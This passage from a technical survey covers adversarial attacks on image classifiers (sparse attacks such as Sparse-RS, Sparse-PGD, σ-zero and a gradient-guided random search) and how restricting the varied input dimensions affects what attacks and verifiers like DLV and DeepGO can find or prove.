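Five is probably the number of dimensions DLV varies at a time, not a limit on the total it can change. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, so changing five of them can move an image by at most √5, or about 2.2. The reported distances are around 7, so the searches changed many more than five pixels. DLV divides a region into groups of dimensions, which Huang and colleagues call features, and can vary one group after another.

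### Searches that revise their choice

A ranking made at the original input becomes outdated as the search moves away from it. Most work on this problem concerns sparse attacks, which can choose any t or fewer pixels and change each to any valid colour. Every image such an attack tries lies in some restricted region, but the set S keeps changing.

Sparse-RS, a random search, is the simplest of the strong attacks. It first sets t randomly chosen pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it randomly swaps some of these pixels for others and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. It is a black-box attack, meaning that it uses only the network's outputs, whereas a white-box attack also uses gradients.

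Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, adapt PGD to the same task. They write the change to the image as a product, δ = p ⊙ m, in which p holds a new colour offset for every pixel and the mask m is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 for the rest. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so each pixel also has a continuous score. At each step the attack

- moves the offsets p in the direction of the gradient's sign,
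- moves the scores along their own gradient, and
- selects the t pixels with the highest scores as the new mask.

Small changes in the scores usually leave the same pixels ranked highest, so the search can get stuck. If the mask stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores. Zhong and Liu also run a second version that updates the offsets of unselected pixels, so that a pixel already has a promising colour when it enters the mask. Their standard test, sparse-AutoAttack, runs both versions and Sparse-RS for up to 10,000 steps each, and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds.

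The σ-zero attack has no fixed limit on the number of changes and looks for the smallest number that works. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. Because the sum is smooth, gradient descent can reduce it together with the loss. Gradient descent alone leaves many tiny changes, so after each step the attack resets to zero every change below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image is adversarial, and falls otherwise. A dimension can therefore be reset to zero at one step and changed again later.

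On the hardest of the CIFAR-10 networks for which the paper gives full results, σ-zero changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 input values, compared with 52 for the best of the fast competing attacks. A slower attack that starts from an image of another class changed 34. On an ordinary network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, σ-zero changed a median of 5 values and took 1.2 seconds per image, while the slower attack changed 7 and took 232 seconds.

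*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) compared these attacks with a new one, gradient-guided random search (GRS), on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet networks. It also included GreedyPixel, which ranks pixels by gradient at the original image and never revises the order. The table shows the percentage of images that each attack failed to break, so a lower percentage means a stronger attack. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the result of the better of the two versions.

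| Network | Pixels allowed | GreedyPixel | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 61.1 | 26.7 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, robust under ℓ∞ (Wang) | 20 | 48.2 | 18.8 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, robust under ℓ2 (Sehwag) | 20 | 58.4 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
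| ImageNet, robust transformer | 50 | 58.6 | 37.2 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

GreedyPixel's results suggest that a fixed pixel order makes an attack less effective. With five pixels on the ordinary network, GreedyPixel left ten times as many images unbroken as GRS did. The attacks differ in other ways too, so not all of the gap comes from the fixed order.

Differences in method may explain why Cinà and colleagues and GRS's later evaluation seem to disagree about σ-zero. Cinà and colleagues, who found it stronger than Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons, counted changed colour values, whereas GRS's evaluation counts changed pixels. Changing all three colour values of one pixel counts as three changes by their measure but one by GRS's, so an attack that minimises changed colour values may change more pixels than it needs to. Cinà and colleagues also allowed 1,000 steps, or 2,000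 for Sparse-RS, while GRS's evaluation allowed 10,000.

### How far the gradient can guide the choice

Measurements of the gradient's reliability led to GRS. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but a sparse attack may make a large one, such as turning a black pixel white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the resulting prediction error by λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ measures how quickly the gradient changes as that pixel varies. The gradient's ranking of pixels is reliable only if the predicted gains are large compared with this error.

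To check the predictions, the researchers stopped searches partway, tried every possible single-pixel addition and removal, and compared the true effects with the predicted ones. On the ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.06 to 0.12 for additions and 0.43 to 0.65 for removals. On two of the robust networks, the 0.1% of pixels with the highest predicted gains made the network slightly harder to fool on average.

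The gradient's sign was more useful for choosing a new pixel's colour. Setting each of the three channels to its minimum or maximum gives eight extreme colours, so guessing at random gives the best one 12.5% of the time. Following the sign gave the best colour in 26% to 36% of cases on the robust CIFAR-10 networks from a public collection, and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet.

GRS therefore follows the gradient to different degrees for different decisions. At each step it

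1. draws pixels to add at random, with a mild preference for those the gradient ranks highly,
2. draws pixels to remove with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least,
3. sets each new pixel's colour from the gradient's sign, and
4. keeps the swap only if running the network confirms an improvement.

It also avoids proposing the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap, because the ranking does not change in the meantime.

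The last numbered step matters most. In tests on five CIFAR-10 configurations, accepting every swap raised the share of images the attack failed to break by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points. In a closely related version of the attack, replacing the gradient-based colours with random ones raised that share by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing the pixels uniformly at random raised it by only 0.5 to 1.3. A search that checks each change therefore gains little from a good ranking, because it can undo a bad choice, whereas a search that fixes its dimensions at the start can't.

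Checking each change also helps when the gradient is misleading. On two networks that Zhong and Liu trained to resist Sparse-PGD, the predicted order of pixels was negatively correlated with the true order. The better version of Sparse-PGD left 75% to 81% of images unbroken, while Sparse-RS, which ignores gradients, left 35% and 61%. Testing with Sparse-PGD alone would therefore greatly overestimate how robust these networks are.

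More than one set of dimensions often works. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks that limit the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. Such attacks tend to make large changes to a few inputs. They kept the total budget and capped the change to each input. In all 18 combinations of attack and ordinary network, some cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. At those caps, the effective number of changed inputs nearly tripled in the median case. Results varied more among networks trained for robustness.

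The cap has to apply during the search. Trimming a finished perturbation to fit the cap, without redistributing the change elsewhere, lowered the attack's success rate by up to 88 percentage points. The same reasoning counts against running an unrestricted attack and keeping only its few largest changes, because the search did not optimize those few to succeed on their own.

A search can also simplify the choice by selecting groups of pixels. A 5 × 5 patch fits into a 32 × 32 image in 784 positions, whereas there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 25 separate pixels. Zhong and Liu extend Sparse-PGD to rows, patches and other shapes by giving each position one score. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a smoothed count that has a similar purpose to σ-zero's and can apply to single values, whole pixels or larger groups.

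### What varying fewer dimensions saves

How much computation a restriction saves depends on how the search gets its information. Backpropagation computes the derivatives with respect to all inputs in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes. PGD still needs this pass when it may vary only five pixels, but it discards most of the derivatives. It saves a little arithmetic in the first layer and in the update, but the time per step barely changes. Sparse-PGD and GRS both take as much computation per step as three forward passes, however few pixels they may change.

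A black-box attack can estimate a gradient by finite differences. It runs the network once on the current input, then once more for each dimension it varies, changing only that dimension slightly and recording the difference in the output. Estimating the gradient over k dimensions therefore takes k + 1 runs, and each dimension left fixed saves one run per estimate.

A grid search tries every combination of r values for each of k dimensions, which takes rᵏ runs. DLV's basic set of changes is a grid with r = 3, because each selected value moves down one step, stays the same or moves up one step. This gives 3ᵏ combinations, including the unchanged one. If each value may move up to s steps in either direction, r is 2s + 1.

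For a 784-pixel image, the costs in forward passes are:

| Method | All 784 pixels | 10 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PGD step | about 3 | about 3 | about 3 |
| One finite-difference gradient | 785 | 11 | 6 |
| Grid with 3 values per pixel | about 10³⁷⁴ | 59,049 | 243 |
| Grid with 5 values per pixel | about 10⁵⁴⁸ | 9,765,625 | 3,125 |
| Grid with all 256 values per pixel | about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | about 10²⁴ | about 10¹² |

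Restricting the search makes a grid search possible, but only for very small sets of pixels. At 10,000 runs per second, the grid with five values per pixel takes a third of a second for five pixels and 16 minutes for ten. Trying all 256 values takes about three and a half years for five pixels and is infeasible for ten.

In Smith's MNIST tests, going from five dimensions to ten multiplied the number of combinations per step by 243, but the average time rose only about 18-fold with DLV's rule and 14-fold with IntelliFeature. The searches stopped at the first adversarial example, so they rarely had to try every combination, and the two tests used different numbers of images. Dividing the dimensions into groups also reduces the number of combinations. A search that handles 150 dimensions in 30 separate groups of five has 30 × 243 = 7,290 combinations to try, instead of 3¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁷¹. Huang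 and colleagues justify the grouping by assuming that the groups affect the classification independently.

For random search, the saving depends on whether the restriction keeps the right pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* analyses a simplified model in which h of an image's N pixels are helpful and the attack succeeds once r of them are among its t selected pixels. Suppose it has already selected j helpful ones. A random swap improves the selection if it removes one of the t − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the h − j helpful ones still outside. The expected number of swaps before this happens is

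t(N − t) / ((t − j)(h − j)).

With N = 1,024, t = 20, h = 50 and r = 10, these waiting times for j = 0 to 9 add up to about 300 swaps, each requiring one run of the network. If a perfect ranking cut the candidates to 256 pixels and kept all 50 helpful ones, the total would fall to about 70. A random choice of 256 pixels would keep about 13 helpful ones, and the total would rise to roughly 460. If fewer than 10 helpful pixels remained, the search could never succeed.

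In the first 100 steps on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, proposals that favoured high-ranking pixels and set colours by the gradient's sign improved the loss 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's random proposals. By step 1,000, the advantage had fallen to between 2.1 and 4.6 times. A step that computes a gradient takes three times as much computation as one that doesn't, so by then the guidance did little more than roughly make up for its extra computation. On the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, the guided proposals succeeded less often than random ones.

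Black-box attackers can also reduce the number of dimensions by searching over a few patterns that each change many pixels at once, such as the brightness of large blocks. Estimating a gradient over 10 such patterns takes 11 queries, the same as for 10 pixels, but the resulting images may differ from the original at every pixel. *STROKE* (2026), which attacks classifiers by covering small parts of an image, notes that well-chosen search directions of this kind can need far fewer queries than naive gradient estimation.

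Black-box searches still need more queries than searches that use gradients. In tests by Cinà and colleagues on four ImageNet networks, with up to 100 changes allowed, the black-box search Sparse-RS averaged 390 to 1,170 queries per image and found adversarial examples for 46% to 89% of the images. The gradient-based σ-zero averaged 150 to 490, counting forward and backward passes separately, and found them for 79% to nearly 100%.

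## Which counterexamples does a restricted search miss?

A restricted search misses any counterexample that requires changing a frozen dimension. How much this matters depends on how strongly the frozen dimensions affect the margin. For a linear margin, we can calculate exactly how much the restriction loses.

### The loss for a linear margin

Suppose that changing the input by δ changes the margin from m to m + w·δ, where each weight wᵢ is the margin's derivative with respect to dimension i. A search that may vary only the dimensions in S has to lower the margin as far as it can within a budget ε. Under the ℓ∞ distance, the best attack moves every dimension in S by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The total reduction is ε times the sum of the |wᵢ| in S. Under ℓ2, the best attack changes each dimension in proportion to its weight, and the reduction is ε times the square root of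 the sum of the wᵢ² in S. Hölder's inequality covers both cases. Under an ℓp budget, the largest possible reduction is

ε·‖w_S‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here w_S contains only the weights in S, and ‖w_S‖_q is the q-th root of the sum of their absolute values raised to the power q. The attack succeeds once the reduction reaches m, so the restricted search needs a budget of m/‖w_S‖_q, while a search over all dimensions needs m/‖w‖_q. The restriction therefore multiplies the necessary budget by

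‖w‖_q / ‖w_S‖_q.

If ε is at least the smaller budget but below the larger one, there is a counterexample in the full region but not in the restricted region.

The table shows the smallest ℓ∞ budget that produces a failure in an example with a margin of 1 and 100 inputs whose absolute weights add up to 10.

| Weights | All 100 inputs | Ten heaviest inputs | Ten lightest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
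| All 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten of 0.8, ninety of about 0.022 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 4.5 |

With equal weights, a search that varies any ten inputs needs ten times the full budget, so ranking the inputs can't help. In the second row, ten inputs carry 80% of the total weight, and a search that varies only those needs 25% more than the full budget. Ranking helps here because a random choice of ten would include none of the heavy inputs about a third of the time.

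The loss is smaller under ℓ2, where freezing some dimensions leaves more of the budget for the others. An attack on ten of the equally weighted inputs then needs about 3.2 times the full budget instead of ten times, and an attack on the ten heavy inputs in the second row needs only 0.3% more. Under ℓ1, q is infinite and ‖w‖_q is the largest absolute weight. The best attack uses its whole budget on the input with that weight, so a restriction loses nothing if S includes that input. All these figures ignore limits on input values. A black pixel, for example, cannot get darker.

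A search that fails on one subset could try another, but the same formula limits how many subsets can contain a counterexample. If ε is b times the smallest sufficient budget, a subset contains a counterexample only if it has at least 1/b of the total ‖w‖_q. At most b non-overlapping subsets can qualify under ℓ∞, and at most b² under ℓ2. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove the ℓ2 result for any set of mutually perpendicular directions, including directions that mix all the pixels. They found an average of 44 such directions per image that each led to a misclassification on a fully connected MNIST network, and 15 on a convolutional network. Their budget was large, an ℓ2 distance of 5, which is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white.

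### Random subsets of pixels in trained networks

Trained networks are not linear, but the formula still predicts their behaviour well when the varied dimensions are random. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. For each image, they chose a new random subset of the input values, ran PGD for 16 steps on that subset alone, and recorded whether the network misclassified the result. They repeated this for many budgets and subset sizes.

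Plotting success against ε gave a separate curve for each subset size. When the researchers plotted it instead against

ε·(k/d)^(1/q),

where k is the number of values varied and d the total, the curves almost coincided. Under ℓ∞, then, an attack on a tenth of the inputs succeeds about as often as an unrestricted attack with a tenth of the budget. Under ℓ2 it does as well as an unrestricted attack with about a third of the budget, since √0.1 ≈ 0.32.

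The linear model explains this scaling. A random subset contains, on average, a fraction k/d of the sum of the |wᵢ|^q, and taking the q-th root gives the factor (k/d)^(1/q). This factor is exact on average for ℓ∞, but for ℓ2 it slightly overestimates the attacker's average effect, because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. The argument fails for ℓ1, where the outcome depends on the largest weight in the subset, and the measured ℓ1 curves did not follow the formula. Godfrey and colleagues also suspect that their attack worked poorly under ℓ1, since success sometimes fell as the budget rose.

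They report that success dropped markedly only when the search could vary less than about 10% of the dimensions. This result does not establish a general threshold. The scaling law implies that an ℓ∞ attack on 10% of the dimensions loses little if an unrestricted attack would still succeed with a tenth of the budget. The networks in the experiment had no defence against adversarial examples, so a tenth of the budget was probably enough for many of the images. The success rates also include images that the network misclassified without any change, which made up about 27% of the images on ImageNet.

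When the nearest counterexample is close to the perturbation limit ε, a restricted search can hold fewer inputs fixed before it misses every counterexample. Suppose the weights are evenly spread across the inputs and the perturbation is bounded in ℓ∞. If the nearest counterexample to an image is at 0.8ε, the search must vary at least 80% of the inputs to find one. If it is at 0.05ε, varying 5% is enough.

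The sparse attacks described earlier, which fool CIFAR-10 networks by changing 20 of 1,024 pixels, are consistent with this. They can set each chosen pixel to any colour, whereas a restricted ℓ∞ search keeps the same small limit on every pixel it varies. They also select which pixels to change, and Godfrey and colleagues stress that a well-chosen subset can do better than the random ones they tested.

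### What the theory assumes

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) prove in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that small sets of directions can contain counterexamples even when the margin is not linear. Their result covers two-class classifiers and the ℓ2 distance, and it depends on how well the permitted directions align with the margin's gradient. This alignment is measured by α, the length of the gradient's projection onto those directions divided by the gradient's full length. For a subset of input dimensions, α is ‖w_S‖₂/‖w‖₂, so 1/α is the factor by which the linear calculation multiplies the budget.

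Suppose that this ratio is at least α for all but a fraction δ of inputs, and that the gradient's length is at least β for all but a fraction γ. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that ε is no more than αβ/L. Then the share of inputs for which the permitted directions contain a counterexample is at least

P(m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖ ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ.

If the margin were linear, it would reach zero at a distance of m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖. The guarantee requires twice the budget given by the linear calculation, to allow for curvature. For k random directions out of d, α is close to √(k/d), which agrees with the ℓ2 scaling law.

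An attacker can do better by choosing directions in advance from the gradients of many images. If most of those gradients lie close to a few shared directions, the attacker can use those directions on new images. But these directions usually change all the pixels at once, so they reduce the number of search variables without holding any input fixed.

The smoothness condition is a problem for ReLU networks because their gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore give a second version of the condition, which requires the gradient to stay nearly constant within some radius of each input. They prove that very wide networks with random hidden weights meet this condition, and report observing it in trained ReLU networks too. When they used random sets of directions to attack a convolutional network trained to tell the digits 0 and 8 apart, the success rates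 stayed above the guaranteed minimum.

The theorem guarantees nothing unless the permitted directions align well enough with the gradient. If they are at right angles to it, a linear margin stays the same however large the budget is. Dohmatob and colleagues also mention the SimBA attack, which succeeded on more than 98.6% of ImageNet images by changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of about 150,000. That is 1.1% of the values, but by the scaling law under ℓ2, this restriction is equivalent to keeping about a tenth of the budget.

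### Robustly trained networks

These experiments used undefended networks, and the newer work on robustly trained ones addresses a slightly different question. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared CIFAR-10 networks with and without adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest point where the network's classification changes, then for the nearest such point in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random directions between these.

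In both kinds of network, the distance to the decision boundary grew slowly as directions were added. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter, which suggests that linear estimates should be more accurate for robustly trained networks. But the greater distance hinders a restricted search, because it leaves less slack within a given ε.

Neither measurement tests the scaling law, because Paiton and colleagues chose the directions in which the boundary was closest, and each direction could change every pixel. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) limits attacks on four adversarially trained networks to a small space, but it learns that space from gradients. Neither experiment shows how many counterexamples remain in such networks when most pixels are held fixed.

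### Where the linear estimate fails

The linear calculation uses the weights at one point, but they can change within the region. In the toy network, the margin is 1 − 0.4·x1 − 3·max(0, x2 − 0.5), so its gradient at the original input is (−0.4, 0). The table compares the ℓ∞ budget estimated from this gradient with the budget a search needs.

| Inputs that may vary | Linear estimate | True budget |
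|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 2.5 | 0.74 |
| x1 only | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| x2 only | none is enough | 0.83 |

Freezing x2 more than triples the budget needed to cause a failure, while freezing x1 raises it by only 13%. Under the linear estimate, freezing x2 would leave the budget unchanged and freezing x1 would make failure impossible. The estimate is wrong because the gradient becomes (−0.4, −3) once x2 passes 0.5.

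With the region's actual budget of ε = 1, a search that follows the gradient ranking and varies one input picks x1. It moves x1 to the limit of the budget and ends at (1, 0), where the margin is 0.6. PGD on both inputs from (0, 0) also ends at (1, 0), because the derivative for x2 is zero at every step.

A random starting point can solve this problem. If the start is uniform over the square, x2 exceeds 0.5 with probability 1/4, and the gradient then leads to the corner (1, 1), where the margin is −0.9. From any other start, x2 doesn't change and the search fails. Ten independent starts all fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, and twenty with probability 0.3%. Without gradient steps, ten random points would all miss the counterexamples 42% of the time, because counterexamples fill only a twelfth of the square.

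### Three causes of a miss

The toy network can illustrate separately how a search fails when it freezes the wrong dimension, follows a misleading gradient or tries too few values. The grid search in the last row tests only −0.6, 0 and 0.6 for each input.

| Search | Lowest margin found | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps on x1 from (0, 0) | 0.6 | Restriction: no counterexample has x2 = 0 |
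| Gradient steps on x2 from (0, 0) | 1 | Optimisation: (0, 1) is a counterexample, but the gradient for x2 is zero |
| PGD on both inputs from (0, 0) | 0.6 | Optimisation: the search never moves x2 |
| Grid on both inputs | 0.46 | Coarse grid: every counterexample has x2 above 0.7 |

Each cause has a different remedy. The search over x1 needs to also vary x2. The gradient searches that can already vary x2 need better starting points. The grid needs more values; steps of 0.2 give 121 points, including (1, 1).

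In a real network, the cause of a miss is harder to identify, because a failed search looks the same whatever the cause. A complete verifier can identify it if it can cover the restricted region in the available time. If the verifier proves that the region contains no counterexample, any miss is due to the restriction. If it finds a counterexample there, the search itself was inadequate, because it missed one inside the region.

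Sometimes the optimisation fails because the step size is too small. Godfrey and colleagues found that some standard PGD step sizes kept the attack from reaching the edge of the permitted region. For ℓ2, they set the step size to 2ε/√T, where ε is the budget and T is the number of steps. With 16 steps, each step is half the budget. Without such a correction, researchers could mistake failures caused by the step size for effects of the restriction.

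Random restarts don't guarantee finding a counterexample either. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a PGD run with a random start succeeds with a probability equal to the share of the region from which the gradient leads to a counterexample. This share is 1/4 in the toy network. If it were one in a million, 10,000 restarts would all fail 99% of the time. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states the general result that a randomised attack that tests a fixed number of points can report "safe" with probability arbitrarily close to 1 even though the property is false.

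### How close do attacks come to the true minimum?

Comparing attacks with a complete verifier's exact answers shows how often optimisation fails in trained networks. The verifier can find the distance to the nearest counterexample by binary search. At each step, it either proves that a smaller region is safe or finds a closer counterexample in it. The studies below let attacks vary every input dimension, so restriction does not affect their results.

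In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) studied an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, to try to turn each of ten images into each of the nine other digits. They then ran Reluplex to find the true minimum. Under ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. In these, the average distance was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the true minimum, and the average improvement was about 12%. For an adversarially trained version of the network, Reluplex finished 81 cases and the average improvement was again about 12%.

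Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the nearest counterexample was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Random steps before the descent did not help much, but a small step towards the true minimum was enough to lead the attack there. If the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly on that image for others, so trying several target classes is less of a safeguard than it seems.

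Combining several attacks comes closer to the exact minimum distance. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran seven attacks, including PGD and Carlini–Wagner, on more than 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the nearest adversarial example for each image. The networks had 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and two thirds of them were adversarially trained. The distance to the nearest example found exceeded the exact minimum by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. A faster version of the attacks did about as well. The comparison excludes the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the exact solver did not establish the minimum, and those cases may also have been harder for the attacks.

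*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) found larger gaps for AutoAttack. Starting from the smallest successful perturbation that AutoAttack found, a complete search lowered the perturbation bound by 2% at a time until it proved that no smaller perturbation worked or reached a 30-minute limit. It lowered the bound in 53% of 120 MNIST cases, by 26% on average and 58% at most. Some runs may have timed out, so the true gaps could be larger.

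An error in distance changes the verdict only if ε lies between the true minimum and the distance the attack found, but this can happen often. Tjeng and colleagues determined exactly which MNIST test images had a counterexample and compared the result with PGD's. The table covers four networks with the same architecture, each trained with a certified method to resist perturbations of the size shown. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of correctly classified images with a counterexample for which PGD found none.

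| ε | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The misses were concentrated among images whose nearest counterexample was only just within ε. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest counterexample was close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues warn that a network could therefore look robust to PGD if training pushed many counterexamples to just within ε.

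This probably makes restriction more harmful than it is in the linear calculation. Freezing dimensions can remove the nearest counterexamples and leave only those close to the edge of the region, where PGD does worst. In the earlier example with ten heavy inputs, restriction raises the minimum budget from 0.1 to 0.125. If ε is 0.13, the full search has 30% more budget than it needs, but the restricted search has only 4% more. For a linear margin 4% is enough, but on a real network PGD might well miss a counterexample that the restricted region contains.

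Exact minima are available mainly for small networks, so for larger ones researchers can only compare one search with another. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) tested a sequence of attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Adding Carlini–Wagner to PGD barely changed the average distance for an ordinary ResNet50 (from 0.549 to 0.548), but reduced it from 2.870 to 2.617 for one trained to be robust under ℓ2. PGD alone would have overstated the second network's robustness by at least 9%.

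Better optimisation can find some of the missed counterexamples without covering the whole region. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) replaces PGD with a solver that handles each ReLU exactly. Each ReLU's input is written as z = p − q, where p and q are non-negative and at least one of them is zero, so p equals max(0, z). Any solution corresponds to a real input and its true output, so a negative margin gives a genuine counterexample. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the solver found markedly lower margins than PGD over a wide range of perturbation sizes. It can still stop at a local minimum, so *E-Globe* combines it with lower bounds from a verifier.

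## What can be proved about a fixed subset of input dimensions?

If a search over a subset S of the inputs finds no counterexample, one may still exist among the values it skipped. To rule this out, one can check every value if the values are discrete, bound how far the margin can fall between tested points, or run a complete verifier with the other inputs fixed. None of these methods covers changes to inputs outside S.

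### Checking every discrete change

An 8-bit pixel has 256 possible values. If the property concerns only 8-bit images, testing every combination of values for the pixels in S proves it on S. This takes 256ᵏ runs for k pixels, which is already impractical for five. Testing values at larger intervals takes fewer runs, but a proof then needs an argument about the skipped values. DLV's guarantee depends on such an argument.

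Huang and colleagues call each step from one point to another a manipulation. A step spans a box with the two points at opposite corners. DLV starts at the original input, applies every permitted step, repeats this from each new point, and stops where the steps leave the region. If no step changes the class, this proves the property over the continuous region under two conditions:

- The boxes together cover the region.
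- Every step is minimal, which means that no point in its box has a class different from the classes at both ends.

If a step is minimal and its two ends have the same class, every point in its box must have that class too. But showing that a step is minimal means ruling out a class change inside the box, which is the original verification problem on a smaller region. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical. They argue that in a discrete space the steps can shrink until no values remain between them. That is correct for 8-bit images, but it again requires 256ᵏ runs.

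Without minimal steps, DLV can miss a change of class, as an example in the DLV paper shows. A small network classifies points in the plane as above or below a curve. Each input may change by up to 1 from the point (3.59, 1.11), and DLV tests the nine points reached by moving each input down by 1, up by 1 or not at all. The network gives all nine the same class, but it gives some other points in the square a different class.

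DLV reduces this risk by repeating the check in deeper layers. At each new layer it chooses a region that covers the previous layer's region when mapped back. It also chooses smaller steps, so that a sequence of them can reproduce any step in the previous layer. If the deeper check finds no class change, the previous check would not have found one either. In the two-input example, DLV varied two of the 20 units in the first hidden layer and found a class change that the nine points had missed.

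When the smaller steps had to reproduce the larger ones exactly, they became so small that the check took too long. DLV therefore lets them end within a set precision of the right point. With this approximation, and without a proof that the steps are minimal, a "safe" verdict establishes only that the tested points kept their class.

The subset S may also consist of hidden values instead of pixels. In one MNIST test, DLV allowed changes to at most 40 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer and reported the network safe at every layer. Applying 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels to a 28 × 28 image would produce 32 × 26 × 26 = 21,632 values. If the layer has this layout, a pixel away from the edge affects 288 of them, so a guarantee for 40 would not cover every change to even one such pixel.

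### Bounding the margin between grid points

A grid can prove a property over a continuous region if there is a limit on how fast the margin changes. Suppose that for any two points in the restricted region

|m(x') − m(x'')| ≤ K·‖x' − x''‖∞.

K is a Lipschitz constant of the margin. If every point in the region lies within distance r of some tested point, and the lowest tested margin is m_min, then the margin is at least m_min − K·r everywhere in the region. The property holds if this bound is positive.

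To build the grid, divide each input's range, which has width 2ε, into N equal parts and test the centre of every cell. No point is then further than ε/N from a tested one, so the grid is fine enough when

N > K·ε / m_min.

With k free inputs, this takes Nᵏ runs of the network.

With the coefficient 1 instead of 3, the toy network's margin is m = 1 − 0.4·x1 − max(0, x2 − 0.5). Both inputs range over [−1, 1]. Moving both inputs by r changes the margin by at most 1.4·r, so K = 1.4. Testing only the centre gives a margin of 1 and a lower bound of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, which is inconclusive. With N = 2, the four test points have coordinates of ±0.5. The lowest margin among them is 0.8 and the lower bound is 0.8 − 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so four runs prove the property.

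A looser constant requires a finer grid. If we knew only that K is at most 2, the smallest sufficient N would be 7, and the proof would take 49 runs.

Multiplying together a bound for each layer gives a valid K with little computation, but the result is often far too large. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the smallest valid K is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard.

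### DeepGO

*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) uses a Lipschitz constant more efficiently. Its tool, DeepGO, chooses each test point from the results so far. With one free input, a test at y shows that the margin at any other point x is at least m(y) − K·|x − y|. The highest of these bounds at each x form a sawtooth line that the margin cannot fall below. DeepGO runs the network at the lowest point of the sawtooth, redraws the line and repeats. The lowest tested margin is an upper bound on the minimum, and the bottom of the sawtooth is a lower bound. DeepGO stops when the two are close enough.

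In the example above, fixing x1 at 0 and letting x2 vary gives K = 1. The margins at x2 = −1 and x2 = 1 are 1 and 0.5. The two limits meet at x2 = 0.25, where the lower bound is −0.25. Running the network there gives a margin of 1, which raises the lowest point of the sawtooth to 0.375. This is positive, so three runs prove the property on this segment.

DeepGO handles several inputs by nesting these searches. With two, the outer search varies x1, and for each value it tries, an inner search finds the lowest margin over x2. If each search needs p values, k inputs need about pᵏ runs. An adaptive version saves some of this work by switching between inner searches before they finish.

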